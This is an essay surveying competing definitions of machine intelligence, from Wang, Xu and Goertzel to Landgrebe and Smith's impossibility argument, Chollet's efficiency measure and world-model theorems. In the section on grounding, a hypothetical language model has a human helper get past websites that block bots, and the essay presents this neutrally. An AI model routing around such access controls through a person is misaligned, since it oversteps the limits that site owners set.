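Suppose one program scores 80 every day, and another goes from 10 to 40 in ten days. The first has more skill, but the second is more intelligent in Wang's sense because it gains three points a day while the first gains none. A single test on the tenth day would rank the first higher. Wang thinks single tests work tolerably well for people because people start with similar innate abilities, so whoever can do more has probably learned faster. The same reasoning doesn't apply to computers, because they don't start with similar abilities.

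He finds support in the original IQ, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old has learned faster than average. But modern IQ scores aren't calculated this way, so the argument applies only to the original version.

A rate of learning also depends on the problems and the marking scheme. Raising a score from 10 to 40 may be much easier than raising it from 80 to 85, and no score can rise at a constant rate forever on a test with a top mark. Wang accepts that every test has to use particular problems, so he treats each result as evidence that is inconclusive on its own. If people insist on a number, he suggests the percentage of comparable systems that a system outranks. That number would change whenever new systems joined the comparison, and Legg and Hutter disliked applying IQ to machines for the same reason.

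### Xu's open environments

Bowen Xu, also at Temple University, wanted a definition that most researchers in the field could accept. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with limited computational resources, and general intelligence as the same ability in an *open* environment. By writing "limited" instead of "insufficient", Xu lets ordinary machine learning count as intelligent, though not as generally intelligent.

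In his account, a system adapts if its performance tends to improve by some metric while the environment is fairly stable, and if its internal state changes in certain directions. The first condition partly meets what Crosby and Shevlin wanted, because it excludes systems that never improve in stable surroundings.

By this definition, a calculator and a program that solves hard problems by brute-force search have no intelligence, since neither learns. A microbe has some if it can learn. Xu says that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but none afterwards, when it only applies what it learned. It is less clear whether he would say the same of a language model that picks up a new task from examples in a conversation. Its weights stay fixed, but its performance improves and its working state changes, so it seems to meet both of his conditions.

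Xu calls an agent's environment open if the agent spends its life within a relatively limited area and doesn't know what lies beyond. Nobody has fixed in advance which problems it will have to solve. Its surroundings may change, even fundamentally, and overturn regularities it has relied on. For example, a robot that has spent years in a dry valley may encounter a flood. An agent with limited resources in such an environment will always have insufficient knowledge and resources, so Xu considers his definition of general intelligence almost equivalent to Wang's.

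The openness in Xu's definition is mostly novelty. The definition doesn't require the agent's actions to affect what happens next, or any mistakes to be irreversible. A forecaster that watched a changing market and kept improving its predictions could satisfy the definition without buying or selling. Wang's real-time condition adds a mild form of irreversibility, because an agent that misses a deadline can't go back and meet it.

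Xu also describes intelligence as a collection of principles, which he deliberately leaves unspecified. Some researchers would include reasoning, perception or emotion, and others would include nothing. He would also put Wang's real-time condition in the collection, because not everyone accepts it. This makes the definition easier to agree on but postpones the dispute, since two people could both accept it and still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it.

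### Goertzel's weights

Ben Goertzel, who edited an early collection on artificial general intelligence with Wang, kept Legg and Hutter's method of averaging and changed the weights. His informal definition, which Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, quote, is the "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". In 2010 he gave a formal version, pragmatic general intelligence. It also sums over the time scales on which goals matter, but with a single time scale it can stand directly beside universal intelligence:

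Universal intelligence: Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Pragmatic general intelligence: Π(π) = Σ_{μ,g} ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g)

Goertzel separates the goal from the environment, which Legg and Hutter had combined. The weight ν(μ) reflects how likely the agent is to face environment μ, so a complicated environment can have a large weight if the agent works there. The weight γ(g, μ) reflects how likely goal g is to matter in that environment, and V(π, μ, g) is the agent's expected success at that goal there.

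The efficient variant also counts computing resources:

Π_eff(π) = Σ_{μ,g,Q} ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · [η(Q) / Q] · V(π, μ, g)

Here η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources while pursuing that goal in that environment. If the agent always uses the same amount, the formula divides its success by that amount.

Suppose there are only two environments, each with one goal. The first is a guessing game whose program is 5 bits long, and the second is a warehouse whose program is 15 bits long. A puzzle program is good at the game, and a robot is good in the warehouse, where 95 per cent of the work is.

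| | Puzzle program | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the game | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Success in the warehouse | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Universal intelligence (weights 1/32 and 1/32,768) | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Pragmatic general intelligence (weights 0.05 and 0.95) | 0.14 | 0.775 |
| Units of computing used | 1 | 10 |
| Efficient pragmatic general intelligence | 0.14 | 0.0775 |

The puzzle program has about three times the robot's universal intelligence, because the simple game has 1,024 times the weight of the warehouse. With Goertzel's weights, the robot scores more than five times as high as the puzzle program, but counting resources puts the puzzle program ahead again.

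That last reversal is a reason to be suspicious of dividing by resources. An agent that acted at random, succeeded 5 per cent of the time in both environments and used a tenth of a unit of resources would score 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, which is higher than both of the other agents. Schaul and colleagues rejected the division for this reason, and Legg and Hutter's rat is also an objection to the efficient variant.

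The larger drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights. A warehouse owner and a puzzle club would choose different ones and rank the same two machines in opposite orders. Goertzel proposed estimating the quantities in his formulas by observing a real system in its surroundings. This bases the weights on something other than the tester's taste, but past observations provide little information about situations that have never come up. Two agents with different histories would also get different weights, so comparing them still requires someone to choose a common set. The formula by itself also doesn't require an open environment. If all the weight is on chess, a chess program gets a high score. Goertzel added a separate measure of generality to distinguish broad systems from narrow ones.

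Legg and Hutter's definition still partly has this problem, since its weights depend on the reference machine. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that every behavioural definition relies on some choice of tasks, rewards or prior weights, and that it is better to make the choice openly. He defines capability as the average probability of success over a chosen distribution of environments, and admits that physics alone can't determine what counts as success.

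Djordjevic separates efficiency from capability, which avoids the problem with random agents. He defines efficiency as the useful information a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. In his example, an agent sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, another memorises every combination, and a third remembers only the irrelevant bit. The first two each gain one useful bit, dissipating a minimum of 16 and 24 units of energy, so their efficiencies are 1/16 and 1/24. The third gains no useful information. Across 1,000 environments with varying numbers of irrelevant bits, the three agents have capability scores of 1.00, 0.54 and 0.

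A system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency on this account but may still be highly capable. Djordjevic doesn't rule out calling such a system intelligent, but Wang and Xu would.

### Agents and goals that are still forming

All these definitions start with an agent that has, or receives, a goal. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, think this leaves out the most general part of intelligence, because something has to identify a problem before anyone can solve it. They therefore treat intelligence as a process from which agents, their goals and the boundary between them and their surroundings gradually emerge, and call it open-ended intelligence. They ask what it means to become intelligent, and compare this to a baby learning to talk, who at first says nothing clear.

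They consider whether a "universal goal" could save the usual definition and conclude that it couldn't, because anything an agent did to serve one part of the goal would harm another. This doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, whose agent faces each environment separately and never has to serve every goal at once. But their agent never decides what is worth pursuing, so that part of the criticism still applies.

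Weinbaum and Veitas's argument is stronger when several agents form their goals by interacting with one another. Two strangers who start talking on a train may end up founding a company that neither had planned. To use Goertzel's formula, a tester would need to know how much each goal mattered, but the goal of running that company didn't exist when the strangers met. The tester could give it a weight only as one of a huge number of goals they might come to have. It is also unclear whether the tester should score the two founders or the company.

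If an agent's boundary and goals are reasonably settled, we can measure what it can do largely without knowing how it came to have them. Weinbaum and Veitas present open-ended intelligence as a complement to the established concept. They accept that the fewer assumptions one makes, the harder it is to make the concept concrete and formal. They offer no score for open-ended intelligence, which they say "can never be spoken of clearly".

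## Landgrebe and Smith: the case that no formal definition captures coping with the open world

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the usual definitions of intelligence, which Weinbaum and Veitas only wanted to supplement. In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), they accept Hutter's formula as a robust statistical measure, but only of a "surrogate intelligence" that falls short of an insect's. They argue that an intelligent system has to cope with the natural world, and that nobody can model that world well enough to build a machine that does.

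### Solving a new problem at the first attempt

Landgrebe and Smith consider the best available definition to be that of the German philosopher Max Scheler. For Scheler, an organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately to a situation that isn't typical for its species or for itself. It must do this suddenly, without trial and error, and independently of any earlier attempts at the problem. In Landgrebe and Smith's translation, the solution is also "determined instinctively". Their example is a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem straight away.

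Legg and Hutter also expect an intelligent agent to meet situations it could not have anticipated. But their formula counts reward no matter how the agent gets it, including by trial and error. Suppose a box has a latch that can move in 20 ways, only one of which opens it. An agent gets one attempt in each of 1,000 rounds, the box is closed after each round, and every opening earns a reward of 0.001. A parrot that sees how the latch works earns 1. An agent that tries each movement in turn, and finds the right one last, earns 0.981. By Scheler's definition only the parrot behaved intelligently, yet the two rewards differ by less than 2 per cent. The gap is large only in environments where a wrong first attempt loses much of the reward.

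So the formula and Scheler's definition measure different things, but Scheler's is hard to apply to machines. A machine has no species, and it is unclear what counts as a new situation for a program trained on much of the internet. Ruling out trial and error also excludes a lot of what people ordinarily call intelligent, such as the work of a mathematician who abandons ten approaches before finding a proof.

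In *Jobst Landgrebe, Barry Smith, Why Machines Will Never Rule The World*, a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Szczęch (2024) reports that they distinguish "primal" intelligence, which responds to stimuli and serves immediate biological needs, from "objectifying" intelligence, which appears in thought and language and lets people consider themselves as objects. Landgrebe and Smith think only humans have objectifying intelligence.

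In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith propose a less demanding standard. They define an agent as an artefact that acts in an open environment on the basis of what it senses there. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, but an assembly-line robot or a driverless airport train is not. To be intelligent, an agent must also move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce, a goal that the roboticist Rodney Brooks set for his robots. Ants can do this, and Landgrebe and Smith reason that if no machine can match an ant, none will match a person. Their standard requires action by definition, and an agent that has to stay alive can make mistakes it cannot undo.

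### What they say of Hutter, Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky

In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith give the formula for universal intelligence and credit it to Hutter, without citing Legg. They wrongly describe definitions by Schmidhuber, Yudkowsky and others as "isomorphic" to Hutter's, meaning that they share a mathematical structure. Schmidhuber's utility function resembles the expected reward in Hutter's formula, but it covers one machine's lifetime and can penalize computing time. Yudkowsky's optimization power measures how rare an outcome is and does not add up rewards. The Yudkowsky work they cite, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is about what goals a powerful AI should have.

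Landgrebe and Smith also misread the formula by assuming that it includes only environments the agent can cope with. On their reading, a board-game program such as AlphaZero would face only board games. In Legg and Hutter's version, every agent faces the same environments, which is why Deep Blue scores so low.

Landgrebe and Smith make two substantive objections. First, they argue that the formula ignores active perception, as when a predator watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, because μ, the symbol for the environment, is static. But turning to look is an action, and a fixed rule can describe prey that dodges and hides. Second, they argue that rewards added up step by step cannot reproduce the erratic rewards of a real animal, even a fruit fly. But adding rewards does not restrict their pattern, and the formula allows each reward to depend on everything that has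 happened so far. Both objections depend on the further claim that no computable rule describes the real world well enough, which Legg and Hutter deny.

Landgrebe and Smith followed with a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Its introduction names Schmidhuber among the leaders of AI research whose writings it draws on, and its references include his paper on Gödel machines and Yudkowsky's post on efficient cross-domain optimization. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) reports in a review that the third chapter criticises conceptions of intelligence as maximising reward.

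### Why complex systems are hard to model

Landgrebe and Smith divide the world into logic systems, which people can model well enough to engineer, and complex systems, which they cannot. A nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control. Organisms, weather and conversations are complex systems. The book lists seven properties of complex systems, which Simon summarises:

| Property | What it means |
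|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts, and kinds of part, appear and disappear, and the system's boundaries shift |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways and can change their roles |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic physical forces act together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the possible states do not predict the path the system takes |
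| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context-dependence | The system changes its parts and its behaviour with its surroundings |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones |

The evolutionary character matters most for the argument because it changes which quantities a model has to include. The state space of a system, which Landgrebe and Smith call its phase space, has one dimension for each quantity needed to describe the system. For a swinging pendulum, the angle and the speed will always be enough. Describing a child may require new quantities once the child learns to swim or play tag, and a model built only on the old quantities cannot represent the new ones.

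The 2021 paper applies this to driving. A missile-defence system can rely on Newton's laws because the missiles' state space is fixed. A self-driving car in downtown San Francisco may meet a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball, a combination absent from its training data. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a model can treat many unforeseen things alike if they all require the same response. For example, a driver who cannot identify something in the road can still brake.

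Non-ergodicity is a problem for learning from data. In a school playground, patterns of play emerge, but they can change at any moment and for many reasons. A model trained on even a very long recording of the children may therefore mispredict what they do next. Landgrebe and Smith make the same point about conversations. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, repeats their example of a pause, whose proper length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals.

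But some non-ergodic processes are easy to model. Suppose someone picks at random between two coins, one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and then tosses the chosen coin forever. A long record will show about 80 or about 20 per cent heads, never the two coins' average of 50 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. It still has a complete and very short mathematical description. The playground is harder to model because nobody can list everything that might happen there.

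In the book, Landgrebe and Smith use these difficulties to argue that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence. They say the only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave. In their view, no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain. They conclude that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, even with better data or faster computers, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. The revised edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the same core argument.

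### Does coping require a complete model?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks this sets the standard far too high. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he points out that self-driving cars don't have to be perfect to match human drivers, who have accidents too. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport thinks they have to, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

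Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith's own example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, only evidence that known methods fail. Landgrebe and Smith argue that modelling the brain would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as believing that such an advance would never come. Rapaport considers this an appeal to authority.

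In a 2024 reply to their critics in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument requires a perfect emulation. They say that nobody understands how even the parrot solves its problem, so nobody knows how to emulate it "at any level of exactness". They attribute this to the limits of human mathematical skill, which can describe regularities but not irregularities. I think this answer concedes much of Rapaport's point, because a limit on what people have worked out is different from a limit set by mathematics, and by 2026 machines were doing mathematics too.

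Simon questions what "cope" means, since nobody copes with hurricanes perfectly and the best tools for coping with them are computer models, which are only approximate. If approximate models are good enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon attacks is flawed, but say it is his and not theirs. Their denial seems inconsistent with their 2021 paper, which argues that machines will fail in open environments because nobody can model the complex systems there. Their reply also lists as false, presumably by mistake, the premise that some complex systems cannot be adequately modelled, which is the central claim of their book.

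Without the argument from coping, their case depends on emulation. Simon objects that predicting where a particular hurricane will make landfall is different from simulating a realistic hurricane. Copying a particular person's mind might require the kind of accuracy needed to predict landfall. But a machine with human-level intelligence only needs to be another intelligent system, and doesn't have to match any existing brain.

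### Building what nobody can describe

Stefan Schulz and Janna Hastings, who also contributed to the exchange, suggested that people might create artefacts that evolve. Engineers would then not have to model intelligence in advance, just as nobody had to model it for it to evolve in nature. Landgrebe and Smith call this science fiction. They reply that a machine is a logic system that people have planned, and that it cannot have evolutionary properties because engineers build it from a model with a fixed state space. This reply settles the matter only by definition, since they would have to stop calling an artefact a machine if it evolved, even though people had made it.

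Landgrebe and Smith made a better argument in 2021 when they said that nobody knows how to reproduce the pressures under which intelligence evolved. The Darwin Gödel Machine reproduces those pressures only in part, since people chose its tasks and its language model.

Szczęch makes the related objection that people can build a complex system without being able to describe it mathematically. For instance, a network of many specialised AI systems might become too complex to describe and still outperform human experts. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that any neural network is an algorithm, and therefore a logic system. That is true of each step of the computation, but engineers who know every step still have to test the network to find out which problems it can solve.

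Landgrebe and Smith's own examples support this. They admit that no mathematical model exists for how tyres slow a car, and that engineers rely on tests instead. They also quote Landgrebe's description of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as the product of a process "like alchemy", in which designers try different data and architectures until something works. If engineers can build useful things this way, the premise that engineering requires a predictive model of the result is false.

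### The proofs of 2026

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that the Go program AlphaGo "cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered before". They held that ChatGPT could respond only to prompts about its training material, and that machine learning could not produce genuinely creative output. They noted that AlphaFold did worse on protein families with no experimentally determined structure.

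Mathematics offers a clean test, because nobody can have trained a model on a proof that did not exist. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In December a model at Anthropic settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Computer proof checkers confirmed both the proof and the counterexample.

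In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Landgrebe and Smith were therefore wrong to say that machines can't find novel solutions.

Landgrebe and Smith, who hold people as responsible for a program's output as for Cologne Cathedral, could reply that the engineers deserve the credit. But OpenAI's engineers did not know the proof, whereas the cathedral's builders had a design. Crediting the engineers would also mean crediting a student's teachers with her theorem. Landgrebe and Smith could also say that the models work by trial and error, which Scheler's definition excludes, but this would disqualify mathematicians, who work that way too.

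A more serious reply is that an open conjecture is an unusually manageable kind of novelty. Its statement stays the same while the model works on it, a failed attempt does no harm, and a proof checker can tell whether the model has succeeded. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, October 2026). Landgrebe and Smith's examples of what machines can't do include looking after young children in a playground and silencing a heckler with a witty reply. There is no agreed test for doing either well, and someone looking after children can't start over after a mistake.

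The proofs do not refute this part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. But a gap in performance does not show that machines can never close it, and tests of AI agents on practical work are better evidence of its size than a general argument about complex systems.

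Driving falls between formal tasks such as proofs and open-ended settings such as playgrounds. Accidents are easy to count, but the street keeps changing and a crash can't be undone. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2023 in San Francisco, the city in Landgrebe and Smith's example. The cars stay within areas that Waymo has mapped, and staff can advise them remotely when they get stuck. Within those limits, they cope with traffic that nobody has fully modelled.

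## Must an intelligent system act, or is prediction enough?

Landgrebe and Smith require an intelligent machine to keep itself alive in changing surroundings, so one that only predicts can't qualify, however good its predictions. Legg and Hutter also include action in their definition, but for different reasons. Other researchers define intelligence by how well a system predicts or how efficiently it learns, whether or not it acts on the result.

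### Passive and active environments

An environment is passive if nothing the system does affects what it observes next, and active if its actions do make a difference. The Two Coins Game is passive in this sense, because a guess can win money but has no influence on the coins. Legg and Hutter use the distinction to place their own work beside its closest relatives:

| | Ideal system | Test or measure |
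|---|---|---|
| Passive environment | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active environment | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is an ideal method of prediction. It takes every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and weights each by its length, as AIXI does. The probability of a next symbol is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs producing it. Suppose only two programs reproduce the series 2, 4, 6, 8. One is 10 bits long and continues with 10, and the other is 20 bits long and continues with 58. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the probability of 10 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent. Like AIXI, the method is uncomputable.

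AIXI's programs also take the agent's actions as input, so AIXI has to predict what would follow from actions it may never take. An agent can choose what evidence to collect, which a spectator can't. For example, someone who notices that a harbour café opens whenever the ferry arrives can use the ferry to predict when the café will open. But they can't tell from watching whether delaying the ferry would keep the café shut, because both may follow the same timetable. Someone who could delay the ferry could test this.

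The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, is an exam in passive prediction. In one question, the test-taker sees the letters a, d, g, j and must give the next. The answer is m, since each letter comes three places after the one before. A harder question uses the sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

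The test assigns these questions complexities of 9 and 12. It measures complexity by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, as Schaul and colleagues later did for games, so a computer can calculate it. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the answer is clear and the choice of reference machine matters less. Hernández-Orallo tried the test on people, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable. In 2007 they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

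Their main criticism is that the person or machine taking the test only watches. They say of a similar test by W. D. Smith that succeeding in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator". This is true, but they also accept that ordinary IQ tests, which are just as static, predict academic performance. In people, skill at such puzzles evidently correlates with other abilities. We have less reason to expect this of machines, because a programmer can build a machine that has one ability without the others.

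Legg and Hutter's formula sums over a set of environments that includes passive ones, such as games that reward correct guesses. A system that could only predict would therefore still get a positive score, though a lower one than a system that predicted equally well and could also plan.

### Learning efficiently and compressing well

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For Chollet, skill is only the output of intelligence, and a designer can buy any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, his formula is

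intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The scope within which someone wants to measure intelligence |
| Value | A weight that puts skills at different tasks on a common scale |
| Skill | The level of performance the system has to reach |
| Generalization difficulty | The share of the solution that the system still has to work out beyond what it was given |
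| Priors | What the system already knew about the task before training |
| Experience | The relevant information it received during training |

Chollet measures generalization difficulty, priors and experience by program length, relative to the length of the shortest solution. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Both have priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.8. With value and skill set to 1, they score 0.5/(0.1 + 0.2) = 1.67 and 0.5/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.56, so the faster learner scores three times as high. Dividing by priors also discounts the skills that natural selection builds into animals, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out.

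This definition doesn't require the system to change its surroundings. A task can be a puzzle with a single answer, as in ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles Chollet designed to go with the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals, and warns that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle. Chollet says he isn't offering the "one true" definition. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, makes a sensible compromise, doubting that efficient learning is all of intelligence but accepting that it is one way intelligence shows itself.

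Compression tests require even less action. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with a test of how far a program can compress text. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, because a character that a program predicts with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to store. A character predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one predicted with probability 1/8 takes three. According to Legg and Hutter, the best programs in 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people about 1. At those rates, the 100-megabyte Wikipedia extract originally used for the Hutter Prize would shrink to about 19 megabytes for the programs and 12.5 for people.

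Mahoney argued that a program that compresses dialogue extremely well must predict which replies are likely, and could therefore pass the Turing test. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether a good compressor would turn into a general-purpose AI. They pointed out that a young child knows a lot about dealing with the world that would hardly help compress an encyclopedia.

Mahoney was largely right that prediction is enough to pass the Turing test. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites the fact that they pass the test as proof. Companies also build agents from these models, but usually after training them further by having them act and receive feedback, so Legg and Hutter's doubt had some basis.

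### Deep Blue with nobody to move its pieces

When Yudkowsky proposed his definition of intelligence in 2008, a reader objected that it tied intelligence too closely to action. The reader thought intelligence was inside the mind and behaviour was only excellent evidence of it. They asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody were there to move its pieces. The reader would also call a machine intelligent if it worked out what its user wanted and recommended a nearly ideal plan, even though it would steer nothing by itself.

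Yudkowsky asked in return how anyone could distinguish a Deep Blue that couldn't affect the world from a heavy, inert metal box. Another reader joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate.

This exchange confuses the claim that we need a system's actions as evidence of its intelligence with the claim that acting is part of what intelligence is. Yudkowsky's question supports only the first claim, and it doesn't prove even that the system has to act, because an engineer could open the silent Deep Blue, find the memory cells that hold its chosen move, and play that move against Kasparov. The engineer would find nothing useful in the inert box or the tree. Someone could invent a code that translated the tree's rustling into good moves, but the code would have to contain the knowledge of chess, so a fair check would use a simple code fixed before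 the game began.

Legg and Hutter leave out agents without goals because nobody could observe such an agent's intelligence or benefit from it. This reason is also about evidence and usefulness.

Philosophers have similarly separated evidence from definition. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines Martians who write for human journals, enjoy human films and behave indistinguishably from us. Psychologists then discover that mechanisms very different from ours produce the Martians' behaviour. This would show that one can know everything about how a creature behaves and still have something to learn about its mind, though it wouldn't show that the Martians were stupid. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Block thinks the mechanisms behind a creature's behaviour matter to whether it is intelligent.

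### What a capable agent must be able to predict

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can recover that model from its choices alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it sensed, but the proof shows that agents this capable can't work that way.

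The proof uses dilemmas. Suppose a door opens 30 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. An experimenter gives the robot this goal: either raise your left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or raise your right arm and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot raises its right arm if k is 10 and its left arm if k is 50. It switches arms when k is about 30, so the experimenter can estimate how often the door opens without looking inside the robot.

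The error in a probability recovered this way is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular result, and P̂ is the estimate. The agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The door goal has 201 steps, one for raising the arm and two for each push and its result. If a robot can handle goals of this length and always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error in P̂ is at most about 0.05. If it can handle goals with 20,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.005.

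Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such method can recover anything from agents that optimize only for the next state, so these agents don't need a model.

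Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of their environment. This setting seems more realistic, but Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the agent in the new proof can do as well as possible by making one informed choice and then moving at random until it happens to reach the goal. The result might not hold if speed mattered.

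These theorems show that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. These assumptions rule out traps and a steady supply of new situations. Of the four properties of an open environment, they leave only the influence of the agent's actions.

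No matching theorem shows that a good predictor must be able to act well. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate model contains enough information to pursue any well-defined goal, but a system must still use that information to plan. A beginner who has memorised the rules of chess can predict exactly what each move does to the board, but still loses. With unlimited computing power, planning would hardly be an obstacle, since an exhaustive search could find the best move. For real machines, part of the difference between predicting and acting is therefore the computation that planning requires. Yudkowsky and Wang include the use of computation in their definitions, while Legg and Hutter leave it out.

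The model also has to predict the effects of interventions. A predictor that has learned only from watching the harbour may be perfectly accurate until somebody interferes with the ferry.

### Grounding, bodies and general intelligence

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. Grounding is a consistent link between symbols and something outside them, which gives the symbols meaning. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. Language models can predict without grounding, but motivation and learning require it, because an agent has to know which states are good. To learn about causes, an agent also has to act in a consistent environment and see what happens, though that environment can be digital.

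One example is a language model on a server that has to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. It writes and sells software, compares what each activity earns, and asks a human helper to transfer money or get past websites that block bots. The helper only follows instructions, so all the ideas come from the model. Many company directors also act through other people, which weakens the objection that the model is borrowing the helper's body.

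Ma and Narayanan include an understanding of causes in their definition, so it isn't surprising that prediction alone fails to satisfy it. They acknowledge that other definitions would lead to other conclusions. Their claim that learning about causes requires interaction is too strong if it means that each system must do the interacting itself. Most people know that smoking causes cancer without having run a trial. A language model could likewise read that the harbour master once held back the ferry and the café opened anyway.

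The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in an early 2026 *Nature* commentary that AI systems already have general intelligence. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

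Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, raised several objections. Will Conner replied that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, and that those who stress embodiment mostly care about adapting to feedback from the environment. Daniel Story found the commentary inconsistent because it first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismisses tasks that involve movement as an "anthropocentric bias". Story's objection is good, but it counts against that definition more than against the alien's intelligence.

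The alien is an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense because its answers affect what people ask next, and the same is true of a chatbot. Conversation is enough to meet the formal requirement to act, so much of the argument about bodies doesn't bear on the formal definitions. Conner also thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals, but Legg and Hutter don't require that either, since reward comes from the environment.

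The commentary conflicts more directly with Chollet. According to the commentary, a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took one year. For Chollet, the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge and the extra years brought more experience. Elisa Freschi, another Daily Nous reader, objected that the gap between a child and a language model is far larger than the gap between the two chess masters, because a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the data.

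### Forecasting events without influencing them

Forecasting contests come closer than conversation to prediction without action. A forecaster who gives an election result a probability of 70 per cent normally does nothing to bring it about. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places.

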